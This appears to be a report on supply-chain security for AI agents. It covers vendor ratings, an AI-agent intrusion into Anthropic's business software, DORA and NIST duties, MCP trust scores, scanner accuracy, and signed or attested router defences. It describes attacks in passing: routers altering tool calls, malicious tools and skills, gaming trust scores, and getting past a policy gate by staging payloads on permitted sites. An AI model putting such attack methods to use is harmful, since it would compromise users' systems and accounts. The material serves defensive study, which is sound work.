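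Such observations do have some predictive value. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu, Armin Sarabi and colleagues collected 258 measurements of organisations' networks, including configuration errors and the amount of spam and scanning that came from them. They trained a program on these and tested it against reports of more than 1,000 security incidents from 2013 and 2014. It flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those that did not.

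Those figures are less useful to a buyer than they look. Suppose that 2% of a company's 1,000 vendors will have a serious incident next year. The program would flag 18 of those 20 vendors, but also 98 of the other 980, so only about 16% of the flagged vendors would have an incident. The company could sensibly use the flags to decide which vendors to question first, but if it dropped every flagged vendor, it would lose 98 that would not have had a serious incident.

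The rating company SecurityScorecard has advertised that a company with its lowest grade, F, is 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as one with an A. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan found in 2022 that Bitsight's ratings also correlated with incidents, which carries more weight because insurers lose money if they insure the wrong companies. But a ratio doesn't give the actual risk. If 0.5% of A-rated companies have a breach in a year, a ratio of 13.8 implies that 6.9% of F-rated companies do, and about 93% don't.

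Ratings are weakest on the parts of the chain where agents differ from older software. An outside scan can't show whether a broker encrypts its tokens, which scanner a package's developers use or whether a tool server has started copying mail. A volunteer who maintains a package has no company network to rate. Leaked passwords are a partial exception. A rating of Context.ai that drew on the stolen logins Hudson Rock held might have dropped in time to warn Vercel. But Vercel would have had to be watching Context.ai, and it could have learned to do that only from the list of OAuth grants.

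### Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral showed that an active attacker can find much that a company's own checks miss. Cathedral was founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, and sells AI security tools to the US government and businesses. It was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to commercial products that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration, and their AI agents found a way in through them in less than 12 hours.

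The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held basic account records and contact details for some customers and partners. It said customers' conversations, model replies, source code and model weights were not affected. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company ended the access the same day.

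Cathedral presented the result as a warning to every American company, since flaws in ordinary office software had exposed one of the most advanced. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with normal research practice. Both companies have a financial interest in the dispute, because Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The products' names remain secret, so outsiders can't judge how hard the flaws were to find.

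Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and considered them serious. He described outside applications connected to company systems as a difficult problem for the whole industry, but thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. That seems a fair reading of both accounts. Anthropic's monitoring worked reasonably well and its most valuable systems were apparently out of reach, but the salary data was exposed through products Anthropic had chosen to connect.

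Anthropic switched off the affected products and restored them once their makers had confirmed the repairs. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security praised the response but told TechRadar that someone independent should verify that the attack routes are closed. A customer could do part of this by repeating the original attack after the repair, with the vendor's permission, though that permission may be hard to get. Cathedral had an invitation from Anthropic and still ended up in a dispute about the rules. Customers who probe a supplier's servers uninvited may break their contract or the law.

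### What DORA and NIST require

European financial companies can't rely on vendors' goodwill for such permission. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It covers their suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT), which would normally include the model provider or integration broker behind a bank's agent.

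A firm must keep a register of its ICT contracts and mark those that support critical or important functions. For these functions, the firm needs a contractual right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a tested plan for leaving it. The register must also list the subcontractors that effectively underpin the services supporting these functions, and their position in the supply chain. This goes further than most companies' inventories.

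A supplementary regulation from 2025 requires the supplier to announce important changes to its subcontracting in time for the firm to assess them. The firm can object and in some cases end the contract. The supplier's contracts with its subcontractors must give the firm the same inspection rights over them. The European supervisory authorities had also drafted an article on monitoring the whole chain, but the European Commission removed it because it went beyond what the act authorised. The firm is still responsible for the risk.

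DORA's contract rules rarely cover open-source software, because a bank that installs an open-source package normally has no contract with its developers. A separate rule on technical vulnerabilities partly fills this gap by requiring firms to track the open-source libraries in services that support critical functions. DORA's main strength is that a bank's lawyers can cite it when a large supplier refuses an audit. It also lets several customers share one audit, which means less work for the supplier.

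Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is mostly voluntary for private companies, though a contract may require them to follow it. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024) recommends that organisations know their suppliers, rank them by importance, monitor them throughout the relationship and include them in incident plans. This is close to the procedure described above, but each organisation decides how and how often to check its suppliers. A longer NIST guide, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*, gives detailed controls and recommends extending them to suppliers' suppliers where the risk justifies it.

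NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) also recommends regular monitoring of outside AI components, including pre-trained models, and plans for when a high-risk one fails. In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. None of these documents gives a customer the right to enter a supplier's premises or read its logs, so a contract has to grant that right.

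### Cost, small vendors and missing rights

If one review takes three hours, checking fifty services takes 150 hours a year when done annually and 1,800 when done monthly. The monthly schedule is roughly a full-time job, which a company of 40 people is unlikely to pay for. Monthly reviews of only the seven services with the most access would take 252 hours a year. The company could leave the rest to automatic checks of package versions and OAuth grants, but it would find some faults late. The freelance programmer can do much less, but she can remove unused grants twice a year in a few minutes, which deals with one of the likelier ways she could lose her accounts.

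Small vendors have a stronger complaint, because even a $5,000 audit package is a lot for a two-person company. A volunteer who maintains a free software package has no reason to fill in anybody's questionnaire. If buyers still insist on a report, they favour large vendors, which are not always safer, and push small ones towards the cheapest auditor. DeepDelver's company bought from Delve partly because it wanted to get the audit "over with". A buyer could instead accept direct evidence that costs little to produce, such as a public build process, short-lived publishing credentials or a recent test by an outsider. But it would then need someone who can understand that evidence, and purchasing departments often lack such a person.

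The lack of rights over subcontractors is the hardest problem to fix. Outside regulated industries, a customer's contract is with the first company, which may have promised its own suppliers confidentiality. A large customer can demand subcontractors' names and audit rights as a condition of buying, but the programmer, who accepts standard terms by ticking a box, can't. She can still decide what to connect. A broker that holds a token for one code repository exposes only that repository, however many unknown subcontractors it uses.

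## Trust scores for APIs and tool servers

The programmer can't demand an audit, but she can look up a trust score, a number or grade that summarizes evidence about how safe or reliable a service is. Several websites publish such scores for MCP servers and skills, usually for free, and some let an agent check the score before it connects. How much a score protects her depends on the evidence behind it, which differs widely between the published methods.

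### What the scores measure

The easiest evidence to collect is what publishers enter in a registry. GitGenAI's *Trust Scorecard methodology* uses these entries to award up to 100 points: 30 for the publisher's identity, 25 for transparency, 20 for stability, 15 for connection options and 10 for freshness. A link to the source code earns 15 points, a logo 5, and a description of at least 100 characters 5. Publishers on a list of known companies, such as Google and Stripe, get all 30 identity points, while unrecognised publishers with a public repository get 10.

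A stranger can therefore reach 80 points, a B, by filling in every field. An honest but little-known company that keeps its code private can get at most 55, a C. GitGenAI doesn't scan code or watch servers run, and it advises users to combine its score with tools that do.

MCP Trust Registry scans each server and publishes a danger grade from A to F. It separately rates transparency by how fully the server's author has annotated its tools. A low grade on an opaque server means "cannot verify safe", which a single combined grade would hide. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) also starts from weaknesses in servers' code, but scores each threat by its likelihood and impact.

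Other scores use measurements of the running server. Dominion Observatory's *What Is an MCP Server Trust Score?* (2026) lists four: how often the server is reachable, how fast it responds, what share of calls return a valid response, and whether its behaviour drifts. These produce a runtime score R. A static score S covers registry metadata, documentation and activity on GitHub. The total is

T = 0.3S + 0.7R.

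A server with a static score of 90 and a runtime score of 98 gets 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 98 = 95.6, far above the average of 64.3 that Dominion Observatory reports. The score helps the programmer choose between two search servers, because a server that scores this high will rarely keep the assistant waiting. She can't use it to tell whether the server is malicious now or will become malicious later. For example, postmark-mcp could have done well on all four measurements while it copied its users' mail.

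Evidence also gets old. Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, describe Unbrowse, a shared index of routes, which are recorded ways to call a website's internal APIs. They calculate a route's freshness as

1 / (1 + d/30),

where d is the number of days since the last update. Freshness is 1 today, 0.5 after 30 days, 0.25 after 90 days and about 0.08 after a year. When an agent searches the index, freshness makes up 15% of a route's ranking, proven reliability 30%, verification 15%, and the match with the agent's request 40%. A year without an update therefore costs a route only about 0.14 points out of 1, and a somewhat closer match to the request can make up for it.

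This kind of decay suits a route that stops working when a website changes, but it works poorly for a hostile update, which resets d to zero and raises the score. A cooldown has the opposite effect because it blocks new package releases. A safer scoring rule would discard most or all of the reliability record whenever the code changed.

### Averages and caps

Any weighted average lets good results make up for a bad one. Suppose a service scores 95 on nine components and 25 on security. With equal weights, its average is

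(9 × 95 + 25) / 10 = 88,

which looks like a good result for a service that has failed on security.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a cap. It rates whole agents, not APIs, but the same rule could apply to either. It combines ten component scores and gives security a weight of only 0.08, so the example above would average 89.4, higher than with equal weights. However, if security, integrity of execution or faithfulness to tool results scores 29.9 or below, the total can't exceed 30, so the example would get 30. MCP Trust Registry also limits a server's grade when its scan finds a critical problem.

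With the cap, a tiny change in the security score can greatly change the total. If the security score in the example rose from 29.9 to 30, the total would jump from 30 to 89.8, although the agent would hardly be safer. The security score is also a weighted average over six kinds of attack, so it can hide a failure against one or two of them. An agent that scored 0 against poisoned tools and malicious MCP servers, and 100 against the other four, would have a security score of 70, and the cap would not apply. Someone choosing an agent to use with strangers' tool servers should look at those two results separately, which is possible because Nag and colleagues include the component scores in their report. They acknowledge that they still need to calibrate the weights.

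### Passing scores along a chain

Suppose the programmer's broker uses a cloud host, the host uses another supplier, and so on for five links, each with a score of 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, while taking the lowest gives 0.9.

Multiplying the scores treats each one as a probability and, like the earlier formula for fifty services, assumes that failures are independent. Taking the minimum is correct if the other links fail only when the weakest one does. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance that all five links hold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. *Transitive Trust*, a teaching slide from Columbia University, equates the security of a whole trust graph with that of its weakest link. This is a useful warning, but as a calculation it is usually too optimistic, because it gives a chain of fifty links at 0.9 the same score as a single link.

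Published trust scores aren't probabilities. A score of 90 from GitGenAI doesn't mean that a server has a 10% chance of failing. Converting the score to a probability would require checking how often servers with similar scores have failed. Without that, multiplying five scores together gives a number that looks precise but has no clear meaning.

*Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) questions the common assumption that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. Under that assumption, B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's agreement. *Living in an impossible world* (Christianson, 2013) adds that people who analyse security protocols use trust as a substitute for knowing something for certain, so the less trust users need, the better. Passing trust on without people's agreement is harmful because it takes away their control over their risks, and sometimes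 even their knowledge of them.

Hyperagent's users were in this position when they learned that Composio held their tokens. A combined score for the chain might have shown them some risk, but they still would have had no say in choosing Composio. The programmer's reasons for trusting a company also may not apply to its suppliers, since her broker could be excellent at storing tokens but careless about choosing suppliers.

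Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions, allows for this by discounting second-hand opinions. An opinion has three parts, belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Let A's opinion of B as an adviser be (b₁, d₁, u₁), and B's opinion of C be (b₂, d₂, u₂). A's resulting opinion of C is

- belief: b₁b₂
- disbelief: b₁d₂
- uncertainty: d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂.

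If A distrusts B, A gives little weight to B's advice about C but doesn't conclude that C is bad. Five links with belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1 each give a belief of 0.59 and an uncertainty of 0.41. Simple multiplication gives the same belief, but here the other 0.41 means "unknown" instead of "unsafe", which is a reason to look for direct evidence. However, the calculation needs A's opinion of B's judgement, and an uptime score doesn't measure B's judgement.

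EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, combines everyone's opinions. Each user divides one unit of trust among the others according to their experience. If c_ij is the share that user i gives to user j, then j's overall trust is

t_j = Σ_i c_ij t_i,

so the opinions of trusted users count for more. The system repeats the calculation until the values settle.

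An attacker can exploit it by creating many fake accounts that give all their trust to one another. If honest users give even a little trust to one of these accounts, trust flows into the group but never out, and the group eventually holds all of it. To limit this, the design reserves a fixed share of trust for accounts known to be good. If that share is 10% and honest users give 1% of their trust to the attacker's group, the group ends up with about 8% of all trust, however many accounts it has. This is a large improvement, but someone has to choose the trusted accounts.

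To prevent this kind of manipulation, Tham and colleagues plan to have agents sign their feedback on routes, but they have not built this yet. Signatures would stop one agent from posing as another, but one person could still create many keys and sign a favourable report with each.

### How well scanners detect malicious tools

A trust score that includes a code scan is limited by the scanner's accuracy. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested six scanners in *MalTool*. They used language models to write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours, such as stealing files, deleting records or slowing the agent down. They also hid such code in 5,727 real tools. To measure false alarms, they ran the scanners on 1,147 repositories of other real tools, which they presumed harmless. The table shows detection rates averaged over the 13 behaviours.

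| Scanner | Malicious tools detected | Malicious code detected inside real tools | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| At least one of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

The Tencent and AntGroup scanners flagged real tools about as often whether or not they contained hidden malicious code, so their flags were almost worthless on these tools. The comparison is approximate because the researchers counted detections per tool and false alarms per repository. Cisco's scanner missed most of the malicious code, including every case of false records inserted into a database, but its alarms were usually correct.

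VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines, probably did badly partly because the researchers tested it on new code they had generated. Antivirus engines mostly recognise known malware, so VirusTotal may do better against real attackers, who often reuse old code.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 servers contain malicious code hidden in otherwise useful tools. At the rates in the table, Cisco's scanner would flag 37 of the 100 and about 60 harmless servers. Using all six scanners would catch 92 but also flag about 6,500 harmless ones. Nobody could review that many by hand, and a registry that blocked them all would lose two-thirds of its harmless servers.

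A scan of a server's tool list alone is much weaker. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's MCP scanner on the tool lists of servers that the researchers had tampered with. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, no better than chance. It missed reworded instructions and changes made only to a server's code.

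Results for skill scanners vary widely between tests. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner detected 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. With a language model added, it detected fewer malicious skills and flagged more benign ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a local configuration of Cisco's scanner detected 6.5% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.4% of benign ones. The two studies used different samples and different rules for turning alerts into a verdict. Users can therefore learn very little from a registry's "scanned by Cisco" label unless the registry also gives the scanner's version, settings and threshold.

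### How often scanners agree

Scanners often disagree, which makes them harder to combine. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from OpenClaw's public registry. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but all three flagged only 468. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for each pair. *Context Matters* (2026) found similar disagreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, where all five flagged only 33.

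Part of the disagreement is legitimate, because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills the OpenClaw registry judged malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged only 7%. SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, and it flagged 75% of the skills the registry judged merely suspicious. A skill that syncs private health data may deserve such a warning even if its author is honest. These comparisons are limited because the registry's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues also work for the registry's operator and NVIDIA, though their conclusion that any one scanner is a "poor allow/block oracle" does not favor either employer.

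In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two human reviewers examine 180 skills from the same registry, without seeing the scanners' results, and decide which ones needed a closer look. A scanner based on a language model had flagged 61% of those skills, VirusTotal 25%, and a scanner that matches patterns in code and text 22%. The reviewers wanted a closer look at 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

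Popularity does not reliably show whether a skill can be trusted. Xiong and Zhang found that skills still listed at a later date had fewer downloads than those no longer listed in one sample, and more in the next. Staying listed is itself only a rough sign of quality, since a harmful skill can stay listed for months. About 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, so most had no public feedback to score.

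### OpenSSF Scorecard and known vulnerabilities

Researchers have studied scores for open-source packages longer than scores for APIs and tool servers. The Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard grades GitHub projects from 0 to 10 on 18 practices, such as reviewing code before merging it and protecting the main branch. The overall score is a risk-weighted average in which a critical practice counts four times as much as a minor one.

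Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, found that among 2,422 packages, those with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities, with each extra point associated with an increase of 0.5. This is probably because more people look for flaws in popular packages, whose developers also have more resources for good security practices. The total score explained only 4% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities, and models using the individual practices explained at most 12%.

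Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the study with about 146,000 npm packages. They also counted vulnerabilities in each project's dependencies and controlled for the project's age, size, downloads and number of contributions. This time, higher scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities and faster dependency updates. This study is better because it is far larger and addresses the popularity problem directly. *AgOSS* (2026) found no significant link between Scorecard totals and vulnerable dependencies, but its sample of 66 repositories is too small to overturn the larger study's result.

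A good Scorecard total is therefore modest evidence of careful maintenance, but much weaker evidence about sabotage, which none of these studies measured. The poisoned LiteLLM packages of March 2026 bypassed GitHub, so even a perfect repository score would not have revealed them.

### Gaming, paid certification and newcomers

Once a score affects which tools people install, authors have a reason to improve the score instead of the tool. Xiong and Zhang cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Scorecard's "Maintained" check gives top marks for one commit a week over the past 90 days, according to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026). A script can meet that threshold with trivial commits, while a small, finished package that needs no changes loses points. In 2022 the security company Checkmarx warned that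 attackers could forge commit dates and authors to make a new repository look old and well staffed.

Some criteria add points for features that also help an attacker. GitGenAI gives a skill 10 points if its description contains phrases such as "use this skill" or "whenever", because they help the agent recognise when to load it. A malicious author wants the agent to load the skill as often as possible, so they would write such phrases even without the points.

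Trust scores are harder to game when they rely on evidence that is harder to fake than a logo, such as a year of real use by independent customers or a verified publisher identity. Keeping the criteria secret would also make gaming harder, but users couldn't judge the score.

CraftedTrust's business model also creates a conflict of interest. According to its *API Documentation*, the company gives users free scores and sells publishers assisted reviews and two levels of certification. It lists certification separately from the score, and there is no evidence that paying changes a grade. But the company, like an auditor chosen by the vendor, earns more when publishers are satisfied. A buyer could reasonably ask how many paying publishers have failed.

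Trust scores can misrepresent new services even if everyone is honest. A server that has answered 20 calls without an error has a success rate of 100%, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 2,000 calls without an error, that limit falls to 0.15%. A score of "100%" doesn't show this difference, and giving every newcomer a low score makes untested services look unreliable. Publishing the number of calls alongside the rate would be better.

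New publishers can't start with a high score, because a publisher caught stealing could then open a new account and regain a good reputation the same day. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, but an agent can reduce it by trying them on tasks where little can go wrong.

### The scorer as another upstream service

An agent that consults a scorer depends on one more outside party. CraftedTrust runs its own MCP server, so its tool descriptions and results enter the model's prompt like those of any other server. A scorer also learns which services its users are considering. An attacker who broke into a scorer could give a malicious server an A, and every agent that relied on the grade would connect to that server.

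Scanners carry a further risk because they handle hostile code and often run with valuable permissions, as the infected scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline did. OpenSSF reports that a 2025 audit of Scorecard and four related projects by the security firm ADA Logics found nine issues with security impact, none rated above medium. This is reassuring, but few scorers have published anything comparable.

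MCP Trust Registry can run a server's program to scan it. By default, it does so without a sandbox, which its documentation describes as safe only for trusted servers. It also offers a locked-down container for untrusted ones. If its stored data is damaged, it returns "UNKNOWN" instead of an older grade, which is the right choice because an agent might otherwise connect based on a grade that no longer applies. But the publisher hasn't signed the copy of the grades that comes with the software, so users can't verify where it came from. The grades have not changed since 11 July 2026, when the registry stopped its weekly scans. Under its own 90-day rule, even the newest grades went out of date in October.

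### Using a score to limit permissions

Despite these faults, scores are useful filters. The programmer can't read the code of thousands of servers, but a runtime score can quickly rule out those that are abandoned or constantly failing. Even the crude combination of six scanners helps if she has plenty of alternatives. In the earlier example of 10,000 servers, it would clear about 3,400, of which about eight would be malicious. Choosing from the cleared servers would reduce her risk from 1% to about 0.2%. The benefit would be smaller against tools written purely as malware, which the scanners missed more often. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries similarly use validated signals to decide which skills people review first.

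The usual way to act on a score is to set a threshold. CraftedTrust's sample code refuses servers with a D or an F and connects to the rest. A malicious server therefore needs only a C to get the same access as a server with an A.

An agent could instead let the evidence determine how much a server may do. MCPShield goes part of the way by confining a server while it runs, but Zhou and colleagues still have it accept or reject the server as a whole. A graded policy for the programmer's assistant might look like this:

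| Evidence about the server | What the assistant allows |
|---|---|
| No score, or an expired one | Public data only, in a sandbox without credentials |
| Clean scan of the installed version, but a short record | Read access to one project |
| Clean scan, long record and a publisher whose identity she has checked | Changes to one project, on a separate branch |

She would have to approve payments, deletions and publishing whatever the server's score. After a new version, the server would return to the first row until someone had scanned that version. The assistant would use uptime and speed to choose between two permitted servers, but neither would ever increase a server's access.

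Limiting a server's access reduces the expected loss even when its trust score is wrong. Suppose a server has a 1% chance of misusing a token that covers 20 code repositories, and each damaged repository would cost the programmer $500. Her expected loss is 1% of $10,000, or $100. Using a score to find a server half as risky would reduce it to $50. Keeping the original server but limiting the token to one repository would reduce it to $5.

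The policy requires approval more often, and it doesn't suit an assistant that answers all her mail. An attacker willing to run an honest server for months can also qualify for the third row. The attacker could then change only one branch of one project, and she can still review the changes before merging them.

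## Signed replies, attested routers and local checks

A graded policy limits what a tool server can do, but the programmer's assistant still can't tell whether the tool call its router delivered is the one the model produced. Several proposals from 2026 would let the assistant check. Some need the model provider's help, others need the router operator's, and the programmer could set up a few without help from either.

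### Signing the executable part of a reply

A digital signature is a short value that the sender calculates from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message. Someone without the secret key can't alter the message and produce a new signature that passes the check.

Email already works this way under a standard called DKIM. The sender's domain signs outgoing mail, so the recipient's server can detect changes made on the way. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who inserted weaknesses into Django fixes through their own copy of the router new-api, applied the idea to model replies in *Rewriting the Response Path*. Their defence, sign-c, has a signing program at the model provider and a second program, the shim, on the user's computer. The agent sends its requests to the shim, which passes them to the router.

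For a reply with text x and executable part c, the provider signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where s identifies the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request and H is a hash function. The function κ puts its input into a standard form. For a reply, this form contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. It leaves out the text x.

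The shim recomputes b from the request it sent and the reply it received, and passes the tool call to the agent only if the provider's signature matches. If the model asks to run the project's tests and the router changes this to a download, H(κ(c)) changes and the signature no longer matches. An old signature also fails, because it was made for a different turn.

A dishonest router could also delete the signature, which would work if the shim accepted unsigned replies. To prevent this, the shim records for each route that the provider signs its replies and which key it uses, and treats a missing signature as a failure. The router can still withhold replies, but the user would notice.

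The rule and the key must reach the shim by a path the router doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the provider. Users can't rely on a shim they download from the router's operator.

### Why signing the whole message rejects honest traffic

It would be simpler to sign the entire reply, but honest routers often reformat messages. An agent would treat these two tool calls as the same:

- `{"tool": "run_tests", "path": "src"}`
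- `{"path":"src","tool":"run_tests"}`

A signature over the exact characters of one version fails on a reformatted version, whereas κ gives both the same standard form. Luo and colleagues varied which parts were signed in a test with 439 altered replies. When they signed the explanatory text as well as the executable part, the shim rejected every reformatted reply, including honest ones. When they left the executable part unsigned, the shim missed the attacks.

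With the standard form, the shim rejected all 411 altered replies from the team's programming experiments. It rejected none of the 694 genuine replies on AgentDojo, a test set for agents that use tools, so the true false rejection rate on such traffic is probably below about 0.4%. The extra work took 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds.

These results cover reordered fields and changed spacing on one router program. Luo and colleagues did not test replies that a router reassembles from a stream or converts from one provider's format to another. Conversion is one of the main reasons people use LiteLLM, and if it changed a tool call's identifier, the shim could reject a legitimate reply. No provider took part, so the researchers ran the signing program themselves. The overhead they measured is probably realistic, since a provider would do the same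 calculation.

To stop a router from copying passwords, sign-c can optionally encrypt all but a few fields, such as the model's name, but the router then can't read the message to convert it.

*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes an internet standard that also follows the email model. The provider signs the model's name, the time and the exact text of the reply. It also publishes whether it signs every reply, so that a missing signature is suspicious. As drafted, the signature covers the assistant's text but not the data around it, so an altered tool call would apparently pass. A reply also fails the check if it arrives through an address the provider hasn't authorised, which would rule out honest resellers as well as dishonest ones. The draft is one person's submission and expires in February 2027.

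### Routers that prove what they run

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes AEGIS, a design that needs no help from the provider. The part of the router that handles messages runs in an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or change. The hardware calculates a hash of the enclave's program, called the measurement, and issues an attestation, a signed statement of what is running there.

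For the programmer, the process would look like this:

1. Before first use, she or her coding agent reads the enclave program's published source code, builds it and records the measurement. She also confirms that the operator has entered this version in a public log, which makes it hard to give different customers different versions.
2. At the start of a session, a program on her laptop sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation that contains the number, the measurement and a hash of the certificate for their encrypted connection.
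3. Her program checks all of these. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
4. The enclave forwards her request unchanged to one of a fixed set of addresses and returns the reply unchanged.

The operator's ordinary software still chooses the provider account and counts tokens for the bill, but it never sees the messages in plain text.

Checking a router's attestation before sending a request has two advantages over relying on a signed reply. By the time a signed reply arrives, an ordinary router has already had access to the request and any passwords in it. Agents also often receive replies piece by piece and may act on an early tool call, so a signature at the end can come too late. An attested connection protects each piece as it arrives.

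In tests, altered commands, swapped packages, conditional attacks and the copying of secrets all succeeded against an ordinary router but failed against AEGIS. For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, 2.0 more than the same forwarding software outside an enclave. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. AEGIS added more delay to large requests, with a median of 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request.

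The programmer would still have to trust Amazon's hardware, because the prototype runs on its Nitro Enclaves. The security analysis excludes physical attacks and hidden leaks from the processor. An attestation shows only which program is running, so somebody has to read that program carefully, which is feasible because it has only 851 lines. When the researchers planted ten faults in it, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, though a malicious author might hide a fault better than a researcher would.

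The operator can also see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. Earlier research reconstructed parts of streamed replies from this information, and an operator is well placed to do the same because it can use its own accounts to get known text for comparison. Padding every piece to the same size would hide the sizes, but the prototype doesn't do this.

The protection does not extend past the enclave. One of the three services in the tests, OpenRouter, is itself a router, so messages sent there passed through a second router that the enclave did not protect. The enclave could require the next router to be attested too, but the prototype covers only one link. The prototype also forwards messages without converting them, so customers lose that convenience. An anonymous seller who profits from substituting cheaper models has little reason to offer an attested router, although a company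 could make one a condition of buying.

### Recording permitted changes across several routers

Some routers change messages for good reasons. A company's own router might add a privacy rule to every request and remove phone numbers from replies. Under sign-c, the added rule would make the check fail, because the model would have answered a different request from the one the shim signed.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed receipts for such changes. Suppose the programmer's request has hash A. The company's router adds the privacy rule and signs a receipt stating that A became B. The provider signs a statement that request B produced reply C, and the router signs another receipt when it turns C into D. The programmer's software calculates A from the request it sent and D from the reply it received, then checks that the signed steps connect them without a gap.

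She can have the hashes cover the whole request, everything except certain named fields, or only certain named fields. The last option also records which of those fields were absent, so a router can't add one of them without being detected.

For a streamed reply, AEX links the pieces. If H_i is the hash of piece i and its position, then

chain_i = H(chain_{i−1}, H_i),

and the chain starts from the hash of the request. Removing, adding or swapping a piece changes every later value. The provider can sign the chain at intervals, which lets an agent confirm the beginning of a reply before the rest arrives. This works only if nobody changes the stream. If a router removes phone numbers, the agent has to wait for the end before it can check anything.

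A receipt shows that a router made a change and took responsibility for it, but not that the change was sensible. The user may never see the version in between. Guan also doesn't claim to prove that the provider used particular model weights or added no hidden instructions. The user still has to decide whose receipts to accept, since a dishonest router can publish a key and sign its own alterations. Guan has tested a prototype only with simulated services.

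*VeriRouter* (2026) reduces the need for this trust. The router must prove mathematically that its changes to the request are in a permitted set, and the provider ties its reply to that same changed request. A router that added an unlisted instruction couldn't produce the proof, even if it signed the altered request.

### What users can check by themselves

All these designs need cooperation from a provider or a router. Liu and colleagues also tested three defences that users can set up alone. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky commands or random-looking arguments. An append-only log stores every request and reply, and the software can add entries but not change old ones. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the results.

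| Defence | Altered command | Swapped package | Attack only under certain conditions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not tested | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | None |

The gate's perfect score comes from attacks that the researchers' own scripts generated. In a second test, the attacker knew about the gate and got past it every time, by placing the harmful file on a permitted site or running a script already on the computer. The false alarms were all downloads from mirror sites missing from the list.

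Fu and colleagues got much worse results from a similar list of permitted actions, which stopped only 30.8–44.1% of malicious calls and wrongly blocked 29.7–43.9% of harmless ones. Their attacks included faulty code and data theft as well as hostile downloads and packages, which probably explains much of the difference. A list of sites and packages can't detect one bad line in a file that the agent was already editing.

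Screening also misses many of these edits. Luo and colleagues tried a filter that flags improbable text, set to a 5% false alarm rate. It detected 30% of the altered solutions on APPS and 9% of those on Django. At the false alarm rate in Liu and colleagues' test, a session of 100 harmless tool calls would produce about seven false alarms. Reducing that rate to 1% would make screening easier to tolerate, but it would then detect only 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

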